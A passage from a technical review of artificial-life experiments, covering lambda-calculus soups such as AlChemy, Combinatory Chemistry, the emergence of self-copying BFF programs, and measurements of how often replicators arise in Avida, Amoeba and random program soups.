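The first 1,000 runs allowed copying. Each held 1,000 expressions, lasted six million collisions, and received 100 new random expressions after every million except the last. By the original account, these soups should have collapsed into copiers. Many did end with only a few kinds of expression, but others kept tens or hundreds. One held steady at about 380 kinds, and adding new expressions did not affect it.

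Those soups might never have contained a copier. To test this, Mathis and colleagues took the final populations of 50 runs, replaced part of each with identity functions and ran them for another million collisions. Even when they replaced 90% of the expressions, most populations did not collapse. When they left only one other expression in the soup, collapse still took a long time.

The collision rule explains much of this. Suppose that identity functions fill 90% of the soup. They act on one another in 81% of collisions, producing another identity function each time, but each random deletion has a 90% chance of removing one. Even this large share will therefore shrink unless the other functions produce identity functions in at least nine out of ten of the collisions in which those other functions act.

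A soup counted as surviving if anything besides the identity function remained, and what remained often bore little resemblance to the earlier organisation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these soups resist collapse than that a particular organisation can repair itself.

Mathis and colleagues also tried gentler disturbances while copying was banned, replacing ten expressions with random ones or changing the order of collisions. One organisation returned to almost exactly its original membership. Others drifted into different sets, some of which were also stable.

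One run with the ban ended in a closed set of four functions. All four had appeared within a few hundred collisions, but they didn't displace everything else until about the 35,000th. This delay occurred even though no single function was copying itself.

Organisations rarely coexisted when combined. Mathis and colleagues merged 455 pairs from separate runs and followed each mixture for a million collisions. Little of either organisation remained in about 68% of the mixtures, one displaced the other in 27%, and both persisted in 5%. They measured similarity as the number of kinds of expression two populations share, divided by the number of kinds found in either. To count as coexistence, a mixture needed an average similarity of only 0.1 to each original, so 5% is a generous figure. But some organisations drift when left alone, which may account for part of the apparent destruction. Mathis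 and colleagues did not look for composites that had formed on their own, as one of Fontana and Buss's had.

The results also depend heavily on how the random expressions are generated. A random expression may contain free variables, which no λ introduces. The original generator fixes this by adding the missing λs at the front, which tends to produce functions with many inputs. Mathis and colleagues wrote a second generator that builds a random branching tree and places the missing λ directly above the free variable. This inserts a ready-made identity function into the expression.

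Mathis and colleagues tried five random starting populations from each generator, with five different collision orders for each, and banned copying. Populations from the original generator formed varied organisations, while those from the new one quickly collapsed into identity functions. Since the ban prevented direct copying, the identity functions must have come from collisions between other expressions. Once they were common, most collisions had no effect. Mathis and colleagues suspect that the treatment of free variables caused the difference, but they did not test this separately. Both kinds of starting population were random and unseeded, so a random start alone doesn't determine whether organisations will form.

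### A chemistry that conserves matter

AlChemy creates each new function from nothing and deletes others at random. Kruszewski and Mikolov (2021), in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry*, built a system, Combinatory Chemistry, that does neither. Its expressions consist of three basic functions called combinators. I is the identity function and K is the wrapping function, while S feeds one input to two functions and applies the first result to the second. The reactions are:

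I f → f + I

K f g → f + g + K

S f g x + x → f x (g x) + S

Every combinator on the left side of a reaction also appears on the right. S uses two copies of x, so it takes the second from the soup, and the reaction can't happen if there is no spare x. Expressions also join and split at random, but much more slowly. Each reaction is a single step of a calculation, so the system can include programs that never finish.

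The soup started with a million separate combinators, in equal numbers of each kind, and no expressions, not even random ones. One structure that formed was SII(SII), a relative of the endless expression in AlChemy. It takes in one copy of SII, then returns to its original form through three reactions that release S, I and I. This cycle sustains it but doesn't make more copies of it. Other structures kept growing because they added what they consumed to themselves.

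One structure did reproduce. Write A for SI(S(SK)I), which contains six combinators. The reproducing expression is AA, or A applied to A, and one of its possible cycles runs as follows:

1. AA + A → IA(S(SK)IA) + S
2. IA(S(SK)IA) → A(S(SK)IA) + I
3. A(S(SK)IA) + A → A(SKA(IA)) + S
4. A(SKA(IA)) → A(SKAA) + I
5. A(SKAA) + A → A(KA(AA)) + S
6. A(KA(AA)) → AA + AA + K

The cycle takes in three copies of A, two of which become the new AA while the third breaks down into its six combinators. The last step depends on K, the only combinator that can release a long expression into the soup. Kruszewski and Mikolov therefore argue that S and I alone can't support self-reproduction, although simpler self-maintaining structures did form from them. S and K are enough in principle, but no self-reproducer appeared when they simulated a million of these two combinators.

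Such structures are hard to find among thousands of kinds of expression, so Kruszewski and Mikolov used the fact that each structure keeps consuming the same food. They measured O, an expression's share of everything that S reactions consumed, and calculated R, the share it would have if expressions only joined and split at random. A high value of log(O/R) suggests that some structure is consuming that expression. By their formula for R, about one expression in 780 would be SII by chance, and about one in 1.6 million would be the self-reproducer's food. They then worked out by hand what was consuming the expressions that stood out.

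The self-reproducer's food was too scarce to sustain it. It died out about a fifth of the way through the run, returned briefly at two-fifths, completed two reproductive cycles and disappeared again. It had appeared unseeded, in the strict sense, but failed to take over. Kruszewski and Mikolov expect that populations would recover from such shortages in a larger system, but they have not shown this.

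### Selecting for useful functions

Organisations in AlChemy don't perform any particular task. Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025), in *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, tried to steer the soup toward arithmetic without changing its rules. They added "amplifiers", functions that test whatever they act on. An amplifier for addition might check whether a function turns 2 and 3 into 5. If so, the amplifier returns one or more copies of that function, and if not, it returns itself. Random deletion kept removing amplifiers, so the experimenters added more every 100,000 collisions.

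Starting from S, K and I, written as lambda expressions, the soups reliably produced a function that adds one and another that adds two. A function that adds any two numbers arose only once in 1,000 soups without extra ingredients, and random deletion removed it before an amplifier could multiply it. It became common only when Vimal and colleagues supplied a fourth function, P, which rearranges its inputs. Applying P to the add-one function gives addition, so once the experimenters had supplied P, a single collision with a function the soups already made easily could produce it.

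When Vimal and colleagues started from random expressions instead, the add-one function arose fewer than five times in over 1,000 runs. They used the tree-based generator that had led to collapse in the 2024 study, so the other generator might do better. The amplifiers also multiplied "tricksters", functions that pass a test without doing the intended job, and they had to add rules to exclude the most common kinds. These soups were seeded with amplifiers but not with the functions they selected, so those functions had to appear before the amplifiers could help them spread.

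### How much of this is the designer's hand?

Kruszewski and Mikolov object that AlChemy reached each level of organisation only after its designers intervened. The copying ban was the least important of these interventions. Fontana and Buss could lift the ban without disturbing an organisation that had already formed. They also found that rejecting 25% of copies was typically enough to let organisations develop. The 2024 runs produced organisations with no ban at all.

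The filters matter more for variety, because Fontana and Buss used them to avoid finding the same organisation twice. Their collection is therefore little evidence of how common each kind is. The unfiltered runs still produced organisations that differed widely in diversity and in the length of their expressions. However, those runs depended on removing free variables at the start. When Mathis and colleagues left these variables in, a function that ignores its input and returns a constant usually took over.

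The limits on calculation are harder to dismiss. AlChemy needs them because one endless calculation would halt the simulation, so all its results are conditional on some limit. A limit can also destroy an organisation. In one of Fontana and Buss's experiments, a copier helped make a chain of ever longer functions. Older functions kept disappearing as new ones formed, until the functions reached the maximum length of 1,000 characters and the organisation could no longer renew itself.

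Combinatory Chemistry shows that self-maintaining structures can form without a copying ban, filters, random deletion or a requirement that programs finish. Its designers still chose the combinators and made calculation far faster than random joining and splitting. In an earlier version, *Combinatory Chemistry* (Kruszewski and Mikolov, 2020), the soup held only 10,000 combinators, and the software could build missing food on the spot from loose ones. With enough of this help, the same self-reproducer multiplied rapidly and became one of the most active structures, until combinators ran short and a growing structure outcompeted it. In the 2021 version, which removed the help and used a soup a hundred times larger, the self-reproducer still appeared but no longer spread.

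## Random programs that begin to copy themselves

The programs in *Computational Life* are much cruder than AlChemy's functions. Each is a string of 64 bytes, most of which do nothing when the program runs. Later studies of random soups build on the experiment Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran with these programs.

### One tape for code and data

The programming language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, which Urban Müller released in 1993. Brainfuck is very small and notoriously hard for people to write. The original language has one head that moves along a tape of memory, and it reads from and prints to a terminal. BFF has no human user, so it replaces the terminal with a second head and copies bytes between the two. It has ten instructions, each stored as one byte:

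| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | move head 0 one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | move head 1 one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | lower or raise the byte under head 0 by one |
| `.` | copy the byte under head 0 to the position of head 1 |
| `,` | copy the byte under head 1 to the position of head 0 |
| `[` | if the byte under head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
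| `]` | if the byte under head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

A third pointer marks the next instruction to run and moves right unless a bracket makes it jump. It skips the 246 byte values that aren't instructions, though zero still matters because the brackets test for it. Code and data share one tape, so the heads can overwrite instructions, and a program can change itself or its partner while it runs.

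The rules also tolerate errors. An unmatched bracket ends the run, but any changes already made remain. Randazzo and Versari, two of the paper's authors, said in an interview that this was one reason to use Brainfuck rather than a language like C++, in which random text would produce only errors.

In each round, or epoch, the software sorts the 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs into 65,536 random pairs. It joins each pair into a tape of 128 bytes, runs the tape from the left up to a fixed number of steps, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup:

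A + B → split(run(AB)) = A′ + B′

In most experiments it also changes a few bytes at random, as mutations. There is no fitness function, meaning that nothing scores the programs or rewards them for copying. The number of programs never changes either, so a program can multiply only by overwriting others. When a replicator S comes first in a pair and overwrites its partner F, the result is

S + F → 2S

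Very little happens at first, because a random program contains only two or three instructions. But the mixture of bytes starts to change long before any replicator takes over. In a run that Randazzo and Versari showed during the interview, each byte value started at less than 0.5% of the soup. Some later reached about 2%, and one of the instructions that move a head reached nearly 5%. They suspect that copy instructions become common because they often copy other copy instructions, whereas `+` and `-` tend to ruin the code they act on. Agüera y Arcas similarly argues in a Nautilus essay that only code can produce more code, and that a kind of selection therefore operates from the start.

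### A copying loop, step by step

The first replicators in the run that the researchers studied most closely copied a byte, moved one head backward and the other forward, and repeated. One way to write such a loop is `[,<}]`. Suppose that these five instructions occupy bytes 1 to 5 of a program, after one byte of filler, and that both heads start at byte 0. A head that moves off one end of the tape comes back at the other, so the heads travel in opposite directions:

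| Round of the loop | Byte copied | Where it goes | Byte tested by `]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 127 |
| 2 | 1 | 127 | 126 |
| 3 | 2 | 126 | 125 |
| 64 | 63 | 65 | 64 |

The first round has no effect because it copies a byte onto itself. The loop then writes the program into its partner backward, starting from the far end. By round 64, the partner holds bytes 1 to 63 in reverse order and keeps only its own first byte. If the loop continues, it copies the same bytes back to where they came from, which changes nothing.

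If the loop exists only at the start of the program, a backward copy is useless, because it has `]}<,[` at its end and no loop at its start. The program therefore also needs a mirror image of the loop at its end. The copy then starts with a working loop and can repeat the process when it comes first in a later pair. The original never has to run the mirrored code, because the pointer stays inside the loop at the start.

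This loop's closing bracket tests the byte that the loop is about to overwrite, so a zero anywhere in bytes 1 to 63 of the partner stops the copying. The loop copies the beginning of the program last, so even a late stop leaves the new program without a working loop, and a partner that ends in a zero is completely safe.

Swapping the two heads gives `[.{>]`, which tests the next byte of the replicator instead, so zeros in the partner no longer stop the copying. A zero in the replicator still does, but that's a smaller problem because one copy without zeros is enough for the lineage to continue.

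### Measuring a takeover

It is surprisingly hard to tell whether a given program is a replicator. Its copy may be backward or in a different place, and it may reproduce only the bytes that matter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore measured whether the whole soup had filled with copies, using a quantity they call high-order entropy. It is the difference between two ways of measuring how much information each byte holds:

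h = H − K/n

H is the Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs. If value i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the soup, H is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all values. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that could print the entire soup, and n is the number of bytes in the soup. H ignores the order of the bytes, while K takes advantage of any pattern in it. The difference is the part of the soup's structure that lies in how its bytes are arranged. For very large soups:

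| Contents of the soup | H | K/n | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| random bytes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| one byte value throughout | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| copies of one program with 64 different bytes | 6 | about 0 | about 6 |

In the last case, each of the 64 values makes up 1/64 of the soup, so H is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The shortest description needs only one copy of the program and the number of times to repeat it.

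No algorithm can compute K exactly, so the researchers used the size of a compressed file instead. Because a compressor can miss patterns, the file may be longer than the shortest possible description, but it can't be shorter by more than a fixed amount. For a large soup, this estimate of h therefore tends to be too low.

High-order entropy measures repeated structure of any kind, including a simple alternation of two bytes, and a single replicator among 131,072 programs barely changes it. A high value also doesn't mean that anything sophisticated is happening, as Richard Watson, who studies the algorithms of evolution, pointed out in PC Gamer's *Google claims it's been able to simulate 'self-replicating' digital life*. He accepted that the measure rises when replicators appear, but was not convinced that complexity then takes off in an interesting way.

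The hidden tags on individual bytes, which the paper calls tracer tokens, provide a separate check. If a program copies half of itself over the other half, its 64 distinct tags fall to 32, whatever the bytes contain. In the traced run, the total was already falling before there was a full replicator, so some copying was happening during the quiet period. The total rose again after a takeover because each mutation introduced a new tag. High-order entropy takes far fewer computing resources than a complete history of every byte, and Randazzo and Versari report that it agreed well with the tag counts.

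### A replicator near epoch 2,355

In the run that the team traced in detail, a replicator appeared near epoch 2,355, after about 154 million pairings. The early replicators spread in a short burst and then died out, so the run didn't go straight from random bytes to a stable population of copies. These replicators had the weakness described above, and zeros soon filled the ends of the strings, leaving the replicators almost nothing to overwrite.

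The soup again had no active replicators, although its mixture of bytes was now very different. Then a replicator with the heads exchanged appeared. It could write over zeros, and this time the copies filled the soup and persisted. Randazzo and Versari say that such an extinction is unusual and that most takeovers happen in a single sharp jump. Still, the example shows that even a widespread replicator can run out of material it can overwrite.

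Copies in the soup were rarely identical. Many had the same working instructions but different unused bytes, because mutations in those bytes don't stop copying.

### How often it happens

A single run can't show whether replicators are common, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran the soup many times under several conditions:

| Condition | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| random pairing, with mutation | 16,000 epochs | about 40% |
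| fixed pairing pattern, no mutation | 16,000 epochs | about 50% |
| random pairing, with mutation | 128 epochs | 3 in 1,000 |
| the same, with one replicator planted | 128 epochs | 22% |

The 40% figure comes from 1,000 runs. The runs without mutation show that random changes to the bytes aren't necessary. When the pairing was fixed too, only the starting contents of the soup were random, and everything after that followed from running the programs. Too much mutation does prevent takeovers, and in the noisiest condition tested, hardly anything could persist.

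The short runs test a different possibility, that some soups contain a replicator by chance from the start. If this were the usual explanation, takeovers should come early, because a replicator that succeeds in a well-mixed soup fills it within a few dozen epochs. Almost none came within 128 epochs, although the runs with a planted replicator confirm that this is long enough for a takeover.

They also show how often a lone replicator fails. Mutation may damage it before it has made many copies. If it comes second in a pair, the other program runs first and may overwrite part of it. In the branching model used earlier for a new replicator, a 22% chance of survival means that each copy has about a 56% chance of copying itself before it is lost, only slightly above the break-even rate of 50%.

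These figures give a rough estimate of how many replicators formed, including those that never took over. If replicators arise independently, a takeover rate of 40% implies an average of about 0.5 successful replicators per run. If each had a 22% chance of success, the average run would have produced about 2.3 replicators in 16,000 epochs. The true number could be higher, because the planted replicator may have been sturdier than those that form by chance. Randazzo and Versari also expect that other replicators formed and died unnoticed.

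Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded in 2024 that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, rather than through mutation or a lucky start. Their comparisons show that takeovers can happen without mutation and that few happen early. But they don't include a soup where bytes change at random and no programs run, so they can't show that interaction finds replicators faster than random search. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested the conclusion with a method that detects individual replicators rather than takeovers.

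### Spreading across a grid

In the basic soup, any program can interact with any other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed the programs on a two-dimensional grid, where each could interact only with nearby programs. Replicators still arose but took much longer to spread.

In a well-mixed soup, a replicator's copies multiply almost exponentially, so the time they need to fill a soup of n programs grows with log n. On a grid, the copies form a patch, and only those at the edge can spread, because those in the middle have only other copies as neighbours. The edge advances at a roughly constant speed, and a square grid of n programs is √n programs wide, so the time needed to fill it grows with √n.

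Even in a modest soup, copies would spread much more slowly on a grid than if the programs were well mixed. If copies doubled every epoch, they would fill a well-mixed soup of 131,072 programs in 17 epochs. A square grid with the same number of programs is about 362 programs wide, so copies spreading outward from the centre by one program per epoch would take about 181 epochs to reach the sides, and longer to reach the corners. Quadrupling the number of programs would add only two epochs in the well-mixed soup, but would double the time on the grid.

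When a replicator spreads slowly, others have time to form elsewhere. Randazzo and Versari describe different kinds developing in different places and then competing where they meet. In a mixed soup, a successful replicator reaches every part almost at once, so different kinds have little chance to develop separately.

### Forth and a real processor

The researchers also tried other languages, in case the result depended on choosing BFF. Self-copying programs also arose in Forth, where instructions pass values through a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the most recent item.

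Self-replicating programs also arose in machine code for the Zilog Z80, a 1976 microprocessor that powered many early home computers. The essay in Nautilus describes a 200 by 200 grid of tapes on which complex replicators appeared and spread in successive waves. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* later combined this kind of soup with tasks for the programs to solve.

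The Z80 result is partly reassuring, because the chip's designers were building a commercial processor and had no reason to make replicators likely. But the Z80 has instructions that copy whole blocks of memory, which no single BFF instruction can do, so the result doesn't show that copying can arise without much help from the instruction set.

### Why nothing arose in SUBLEQ

SUBLEQ was the one language tested in which no self-copying programs arose from random ones. It has one instruction, which takes three addresses, a, b and c. The instruction subtracts the value at a from the value at b and jumps to c if the result is zero or less. This is enough for universal computation, and people have written SUBLEQ programs that copy themselves.

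Without a copy instruction, moving a single value from x to y takes several subtractions, with the help of a spare location t:

1. Subtract y from itself, leaving 0 in y.
2. Subtract t from itself, leaving 0 in t.
3. Subtract x from t, leaving −x in t.
4. Subtract t from y, leaving x in y.

These four instructions occupy 12 bytes if each address takes one byte, and they copy only one value. To copy a whole program, the code must also change the addresses in its own instructions after each step and then loop back to the start. The shortest known SUBLEQ replicator is 60 bytes long. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a variant of the language in which 25 bytes are enough for a replicator, and again saw none.

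The odds of finding one particular string of 25 bytes are about 1 in 10⁶⁰, and for 60 bytes about 1 in 10¹⁴⁴. These figures overstate the difficulty, because other strings may work too and a soup can assemble a program from parts. But SUBLEQ code is also easier to break than BFF code. The same BFF loop can take many forms, because a few bytes of filler between two instructions make no difference, whereas every byte within working SUBLEQ code is an address, and a wrong one usually sends the program to the wrong place.

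In the SUBLEQ experiments, the difficult step seems to have been the first appearance of a replicator rather than its takeover, since the hand-written replicators worked once inserted. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, notes that in such systems a planted replicator can often take over even where one is unlikely to form by itself. However, no number of failed runs can prove that a longer or larger one would fail too.

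### Does a copy instruction count as a seed?

A sceptic could say it's hardly surprising that copying arises in BFF, because its designers had already done the hard part by providing instructions that copy. Two of BFF's ten instructions copy a byte, and the random soup contains about 65,000 of these copy instructions before any program runs.

Randazzo and Versari acknowledge that in a language with a sufficiently powerful copy operation, everything could count as a replicator, and the result would be uninteresting. But an instruction that copies one byte is far from a program that copies itself. The copying loop also needs brackets in the right order, heads that move in step and a mirror image at the other end. A lone `.` copies whatever byte is under head 0, which is only occasionally another `.`. BFF's copy instructions are therefore part of the substrate rather than seeds.

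Agüera y Arcas's own interpretation makes this defence harder. His essay in Nautilus describes single instructions as the smallest replicating entities, which join to form larger ones. If that is right, the soup is full of tiny replicators from the start, and the experiment shows them combining rather than copying starting from nothing. The essay's account of the quiet period is plausible, but calling an instruction a replicator makes the word so broad that "unseeded" loses most of its meaning.

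Another variant of Brainfuck, in which a program that begins with a particular byte always copies that byte into its partner, comes closer to the sceptic's description. About one random program in 256 would start with this byte. The language's designers therefore provided a working replicator, even if they didn't place it in the soup by hand. Randazzo and Versari report that longer programs evolved to exploit the byte until they could copy the whole string, and that this happened much faster than in many other Brainfuck variants. So a soup in this language is good evidence that a tiny replicator can lead to a larger one, but it isn't clearly unseeded.

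This variant, BFF and SUBLEQ fall in the order that the objection predicts. Replicators appear quickly in this variant, where a single byte copies itself, in about half of the runs in BFF, where an instruction copies one byte at a time, and not at all in SUBLEQ, where copying requires a series of subtractions. This is good evidence that help with copying matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the copy instruction, because SUBLEQ's replicators are also much longer and have no room for filler. Separating these effects would require a language without a copy instruction whose replicators are still as short and as tolerant of filler as BFF's.

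The substrate also provides more than a copy instruction. Cotler and colleagues' objection about interpreters applies to SUBLEQ as well, and Fischbacher gives an example from BFF. To execute `]`, the interpreter has to search backward for the matching bracket while keeping count of any other pairs it passes. That takes a few lines of code, but a molecule that could do the same would be extraordinarily complicated. A real chemistry would also need a source of energy to drive the machinery, whereas BFF programs run without one. Fischbacher still hopes that chemistry is rich enough to reach replication by a different route. An interpreter is a reasonable assumption for a soup of programs, but as a model of how life began, BFF starts with some of the most difficult parts already in place.

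Small changes to these rules can make replicators rarer or prevent them from appearing. In the standard soup, the program on the left always runs first and usually gets to overwrite the one on the right. Michal Tesnar, in *Computational Evolution*, repeated the experiment with every program taking a turn in each position, and replicators still appeared. They didn't appear when execution began at a random point on the joined tape, or when both programs ran at once in alternating steps. Tesnar doesn't say how many times these two variants were run, so replicators may only be rarer in them. But in both variants, a copying loop loses the advantage of running from its own beginning without interruption, which the standard rules give to the program on the left.

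## Does interaction find the first replicator, or does chance?

The first replicator in a random soup may form in one of two ways. Interaction may build it: programs copy useful fragments onto one another, the fragments combine, and eventually one combination copies the whole program. Or random variation may occasionally produce a working replicator, which interaction only spreads. Counting takeovers can't distinguish between these explanations. That requires observing the first replicator when it appears, or measuring how common replicators are among random programs that never interact.

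Chance alone is sometimes enough. Cotler and colleagues mention that John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search.

### Coreworld and Amoeba

*Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes an early version of Coreworld, a circular memory of 3,584 addresses filled with random instructions. The instructions come from Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another. Up to 220 pointers mark the instructions to run next. The MOV instruction copies an instruction to another address, sometimes with an error, and SPL turns one pointer into two.

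Fully random memories mostly settled into loops and into single instructions that kept sending a pointer back to themselves. In one such run, 212 of the 220 pointers were stuck in this way after 435,000 updates.

Runs that began with MICE, a hand-written replicator of eight instructions, went further. Its copies soon broke, but some of the broken ones still contained a loop that copied a single instruction over and over, and these loops changed the make-up of the whole memory. In one run, MOV and SPL came to fill more than a third of the memory and sustained each other, because MOV made more MOVs and SPLs while SPL supplied the pointers to run them. This set maintained itself, but it grew out of a seed. Rasmussen and colleagues believed that a random memory with a suitable bias in its instructions would have worked as well. But a bias did not always produce a self-maintaining set. One seeded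 run ended with a comparison instruction in about four-fifths of the memory, and another filled up with additions while most of the pointers disappeared.

Andrew Pargellis's Amoeba, a simulated computer modelled on Tierra, produced replicators without a seed. Its first version's language was so simple that about one in 100,000 random five-instruction sequences could copy itself, so random sampling alone would have found one quickly. *Digital Life Behavior in the Amoeba World* describes a later version with 32 kinds of instruction, enough for universal computation. Replicators still formed, although only about one in 20 million random sequences could copy itself.

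Pargellis had chosen the 32 instructions so that a replicator would need nine essential ones. But *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies, typically of about 200 programs, whose members had only seven. A program normally needs code to keep hold of its pointer, but these programs didn't because they shared pointers with their neighbours. If each essential instruction has to be one particular choice out of 32, needing two fewer makes a replicator 32², or about 1,000, times as likely to arise by chance. So interaction made replicators easier to find by reducing what each program needed, rather than by assembling programs from parts.

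Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, report a process closer to assembly. They changed Amoeba so that programs located places in memory by matching patterns and the software injected extra randomness. Replicators still formed, although researchers had expected these changes to make them very unlikely. First some instructions became more common than others, then short blocks of instructions spread through memory, and finally some blocks combined into replicators.

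This order of events fits the assembly explanation but doesn't establish it. Once the right instructions are common, random sequences will contain replicators more often, whether or not any blocks combine. We need to know how often random programs replicate with and without the bias to judge how much the mix of instructions explains. The most thorough counts of this kind come from Avida.

### Rarity as information

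Christoph Adami, one of Avida's designers, treats the rarity of replicators as a quantity of information. If N_e of the N possible programs of a given length are replicators, the information that a replicator needs is

I = −log(N_e/N)

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and each extra bit means replicators are half as common. Avida has 26 instructions, so specifying one completely takes about 4.7 bits.

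The measure depends on how densely replicators are spread among possible programs, which can differ greatly from what their length suggests. *From Entropy to Information* gives the example of a string of letters that copies itself if it contains the word "origins" anywhere. One in 8 billion seven-letter strings qualifies. For strings of 1,000 letters, the proportion rises to about one in 8 million, because the word could start in 994 places.

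Adami and his colleagues counted Avida replicators at several lengths. *From Entropy to Information* gives the figures for programs of five, six, 15, 30 and 100 instructions, and C G and colleagues give those for seven and eight. C G and Adami (2021) added an exhaustive search of nine-instruction programs.

| Instructions | Programs tested | Replicators | Density | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
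| 5 to 7 | all 8.4 billion | 0 | none | – |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 1 in 228 million | 27.8 bits |
| 9 | all 5.4 trillion | 36,171 | 1 in 150 million | 27.2 bits |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 1 in 17 million | 24.0 bits |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 1 in 9.4 million | 23.2 bits |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 1 in 18 million | 24.1 bits |

A program of 15 instructions can hold about 70 bits of information, but a replicator of that length needs only 24 bits, equivalent to about five instructions. Replicators become more common as program length increases to 30 instructions because there are more places to put the essential ones. They may become rarer again at 100 because some instructions can stop a program from copying itself wherever they appear, and a longer program is more likely to contain one.

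In these counts every instruction was equally likely. *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life* (2014) argued that drawing building blocks at frequencies closer to those in replicators could improve the odds of finding one by many orders of magnitude. Adami and Thomas LaBar tested this with programs 15 instructions long. They measured how often each instruction occurred in the 58 replicators, then drew a billion new programs with the same frequencies. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many.

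A biased supply of instructions makes replicators easier to find only if it favors the right instructions. All 914 replicators of eight instructions contain the instructions that copy, allocate memory and divide, so a supply that lacked any of these would never produce one. When Adami and LaBar searched eight-instruction programs using instruction frequencies from the 15-instruction replicators, they found about 158 replicators per billion programs. With frequencies from the eight-instruction replicators, they found 2,300 per billion.

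The idea has support outside artificial life. In NASA's *Computing the Origin of Life* (2017), Eric Smith, who studies complex systems, agrees that a biased supply of building blocks can drastically change what forms. But Andrew Pohorille, who studies life's origins at NASA, doubts that the rules of a virtual world like Avida apply to the real one.

Adami and LaBar took their frequencies from replicators they had already found, but a soup starts with no known replicators to take them from. They suggested that a chemistry might still develop a useful bias if its molecules catalysed the formation of others and so changed the mix of parts. That would combine the two explanations, since a replicator would form by chance from a mix that interaction had already biased.

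### How much information a BFF replicator needs

Knierim and colleagues measured a density of about one replicator per 29 million random BFF programs. The base-2 logarithm of 29 million is 24.8, so specifying a replicator takes about 25 bits, the equivalent of roughly three of a program's 64 bytes.

This is surprisingly little, since a minimal copying program in this dialect takes four bytes. Four specific bytes in four specific positions amount to 32 bits, so they would occur by chance in one program in 4.3 billion. The measured density is about 150 times higher, which is what we would expect if about 150 such arrangements worked.

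Amoeba's larger language needs about 24 bits by the same calculation, which is also close to the figures for longer Avida programs. This agreement may have more to do with computing power than with replication. Researchers can easily search tens of millions of programs, but a language that needed 60 bits would probably have produced no replicators for them to report.

### Detecting a single replicator

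Knierim and colleagues, from the same Google team as the 2024 paper, built a detector that tests one program at a time instead of waiting for a takeover. They took up the question after Vassilis Papadopoulos pointed out to them how quickly random search finds replicators. The detector works as follows:

1. Put the program in the first half of a tape, fill the second half with random bytes, and run the tape.
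2. Move the contents of the second half into the first, fill the second half with new random bytes, and run the tape again. Continue until there have been five runs.
3. Repeat the whole chain with different random bytes, to get nine final tapes.
4. Count the positions where the first half matches the original program in at least three of the nine tapes. Then count the positions where at least three of the second halves agree with one another. The lower count is the score.

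A program with a score of at least 48 out of 64 counts as a replicator. Requiring a perfect score would exclude the many replicators that leave some of their partner's unused bytes in place. Random bytes would score close to zero, because at least three of nine random tapes share a byte at only about one position in 780. Knierim and colleagues say that any threshold from about 20 upward gives similar results.

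The odd number of runs allows for replicators that write themselves backward. After five runs, the first half holds a descendant in the original direction and the second half holds a reversed one. The second halves therefore have to match one another, but they don't have to match the original.

The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a different position on the partner's tape. It can also wrongly accept a program that isn't a replicator, such as one made almost entirely of two alternating bytes, with a four-byte copier near the start. Each run shifts the whole pattern by two places, so 56 bytes still match after five runs, but the copier eventually wraps around the end and breaks.

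### The soup against random sampling

Knierim and colleagues ran the interacting soup 100 times and tested both programs after every interaction. The first replicator appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average, or 5 million programs tested. They then replaced interaction with random sampling, drawing a billion new programs from each of several distributions of bytes:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator | Speed relative to the soup |
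|---|---|---|
| random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million | 0.17 |
| interacting soup | 5 million | 1 |
| random, with the soup's byte frequencies | 1.7 million | 2.9 |
| random, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 | 11 |
| random, half of the bytes instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 | 53 |

Knierim and colleagues put the last advantage at roughly 25, but they appear to have counted interactions. Measured in programs tested, like their other ratios, it is about 53.

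The soup finds a replicator about six times faster than random sampling in which all byte values are equally likely. But random sampling is faster than the soup when it uses the frequencies of the bytes that the soup writes. Those frequencies make replicators 17 times as common as in uniform random bytes, which reduces the information needed to find one from 24.8 bits to 20.7. Adami and LaBar hoped a chemistry might find this kind of bias by itself. However, Knierim and colleagues recorded the frequencies shortly before a takeover, so some of the bias may come from replicators that had already begun to spread.

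The soup's mix of bytes isn't especially good, either. For the fourth row of the table, Knierim and colleagues made each byte an instruction or filler with equal probability, which easily beat the soup's frequencies. Adding the value 64 helped further because bytes on the tape can set the starting positions of the two heads. If the heads start 64 places apart, they are at the same point in each program, so the copy lands in the right position without any code to align it.

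These two distributions encode information about the language that isn't built into the soup. The coin toss supplies about six of the 25 bits, and the value 64 adds another two.

### Mutation at the soup's own pace

Sampling also has an unfair advantage because it replaces all 64 bytes of a program at once. In the soup, each interaction changes only about one byte in 100 at first, and one in 50 before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore tried a random walk. They started with random programs, then repeatedly replaced each byte with a small probability and tested every program. Each figure below comes from a test of 10 billion programs and gives the number tested per replicator, in millions.

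| Bytes replaced per round | All values equally likely | Soup's frequencies | Half instructions | Half instructions or 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |

Slower walks need more tests because they often retest the same programs. When one byte in 200 changes each round, 73% of programs stay the same from one round to the next.

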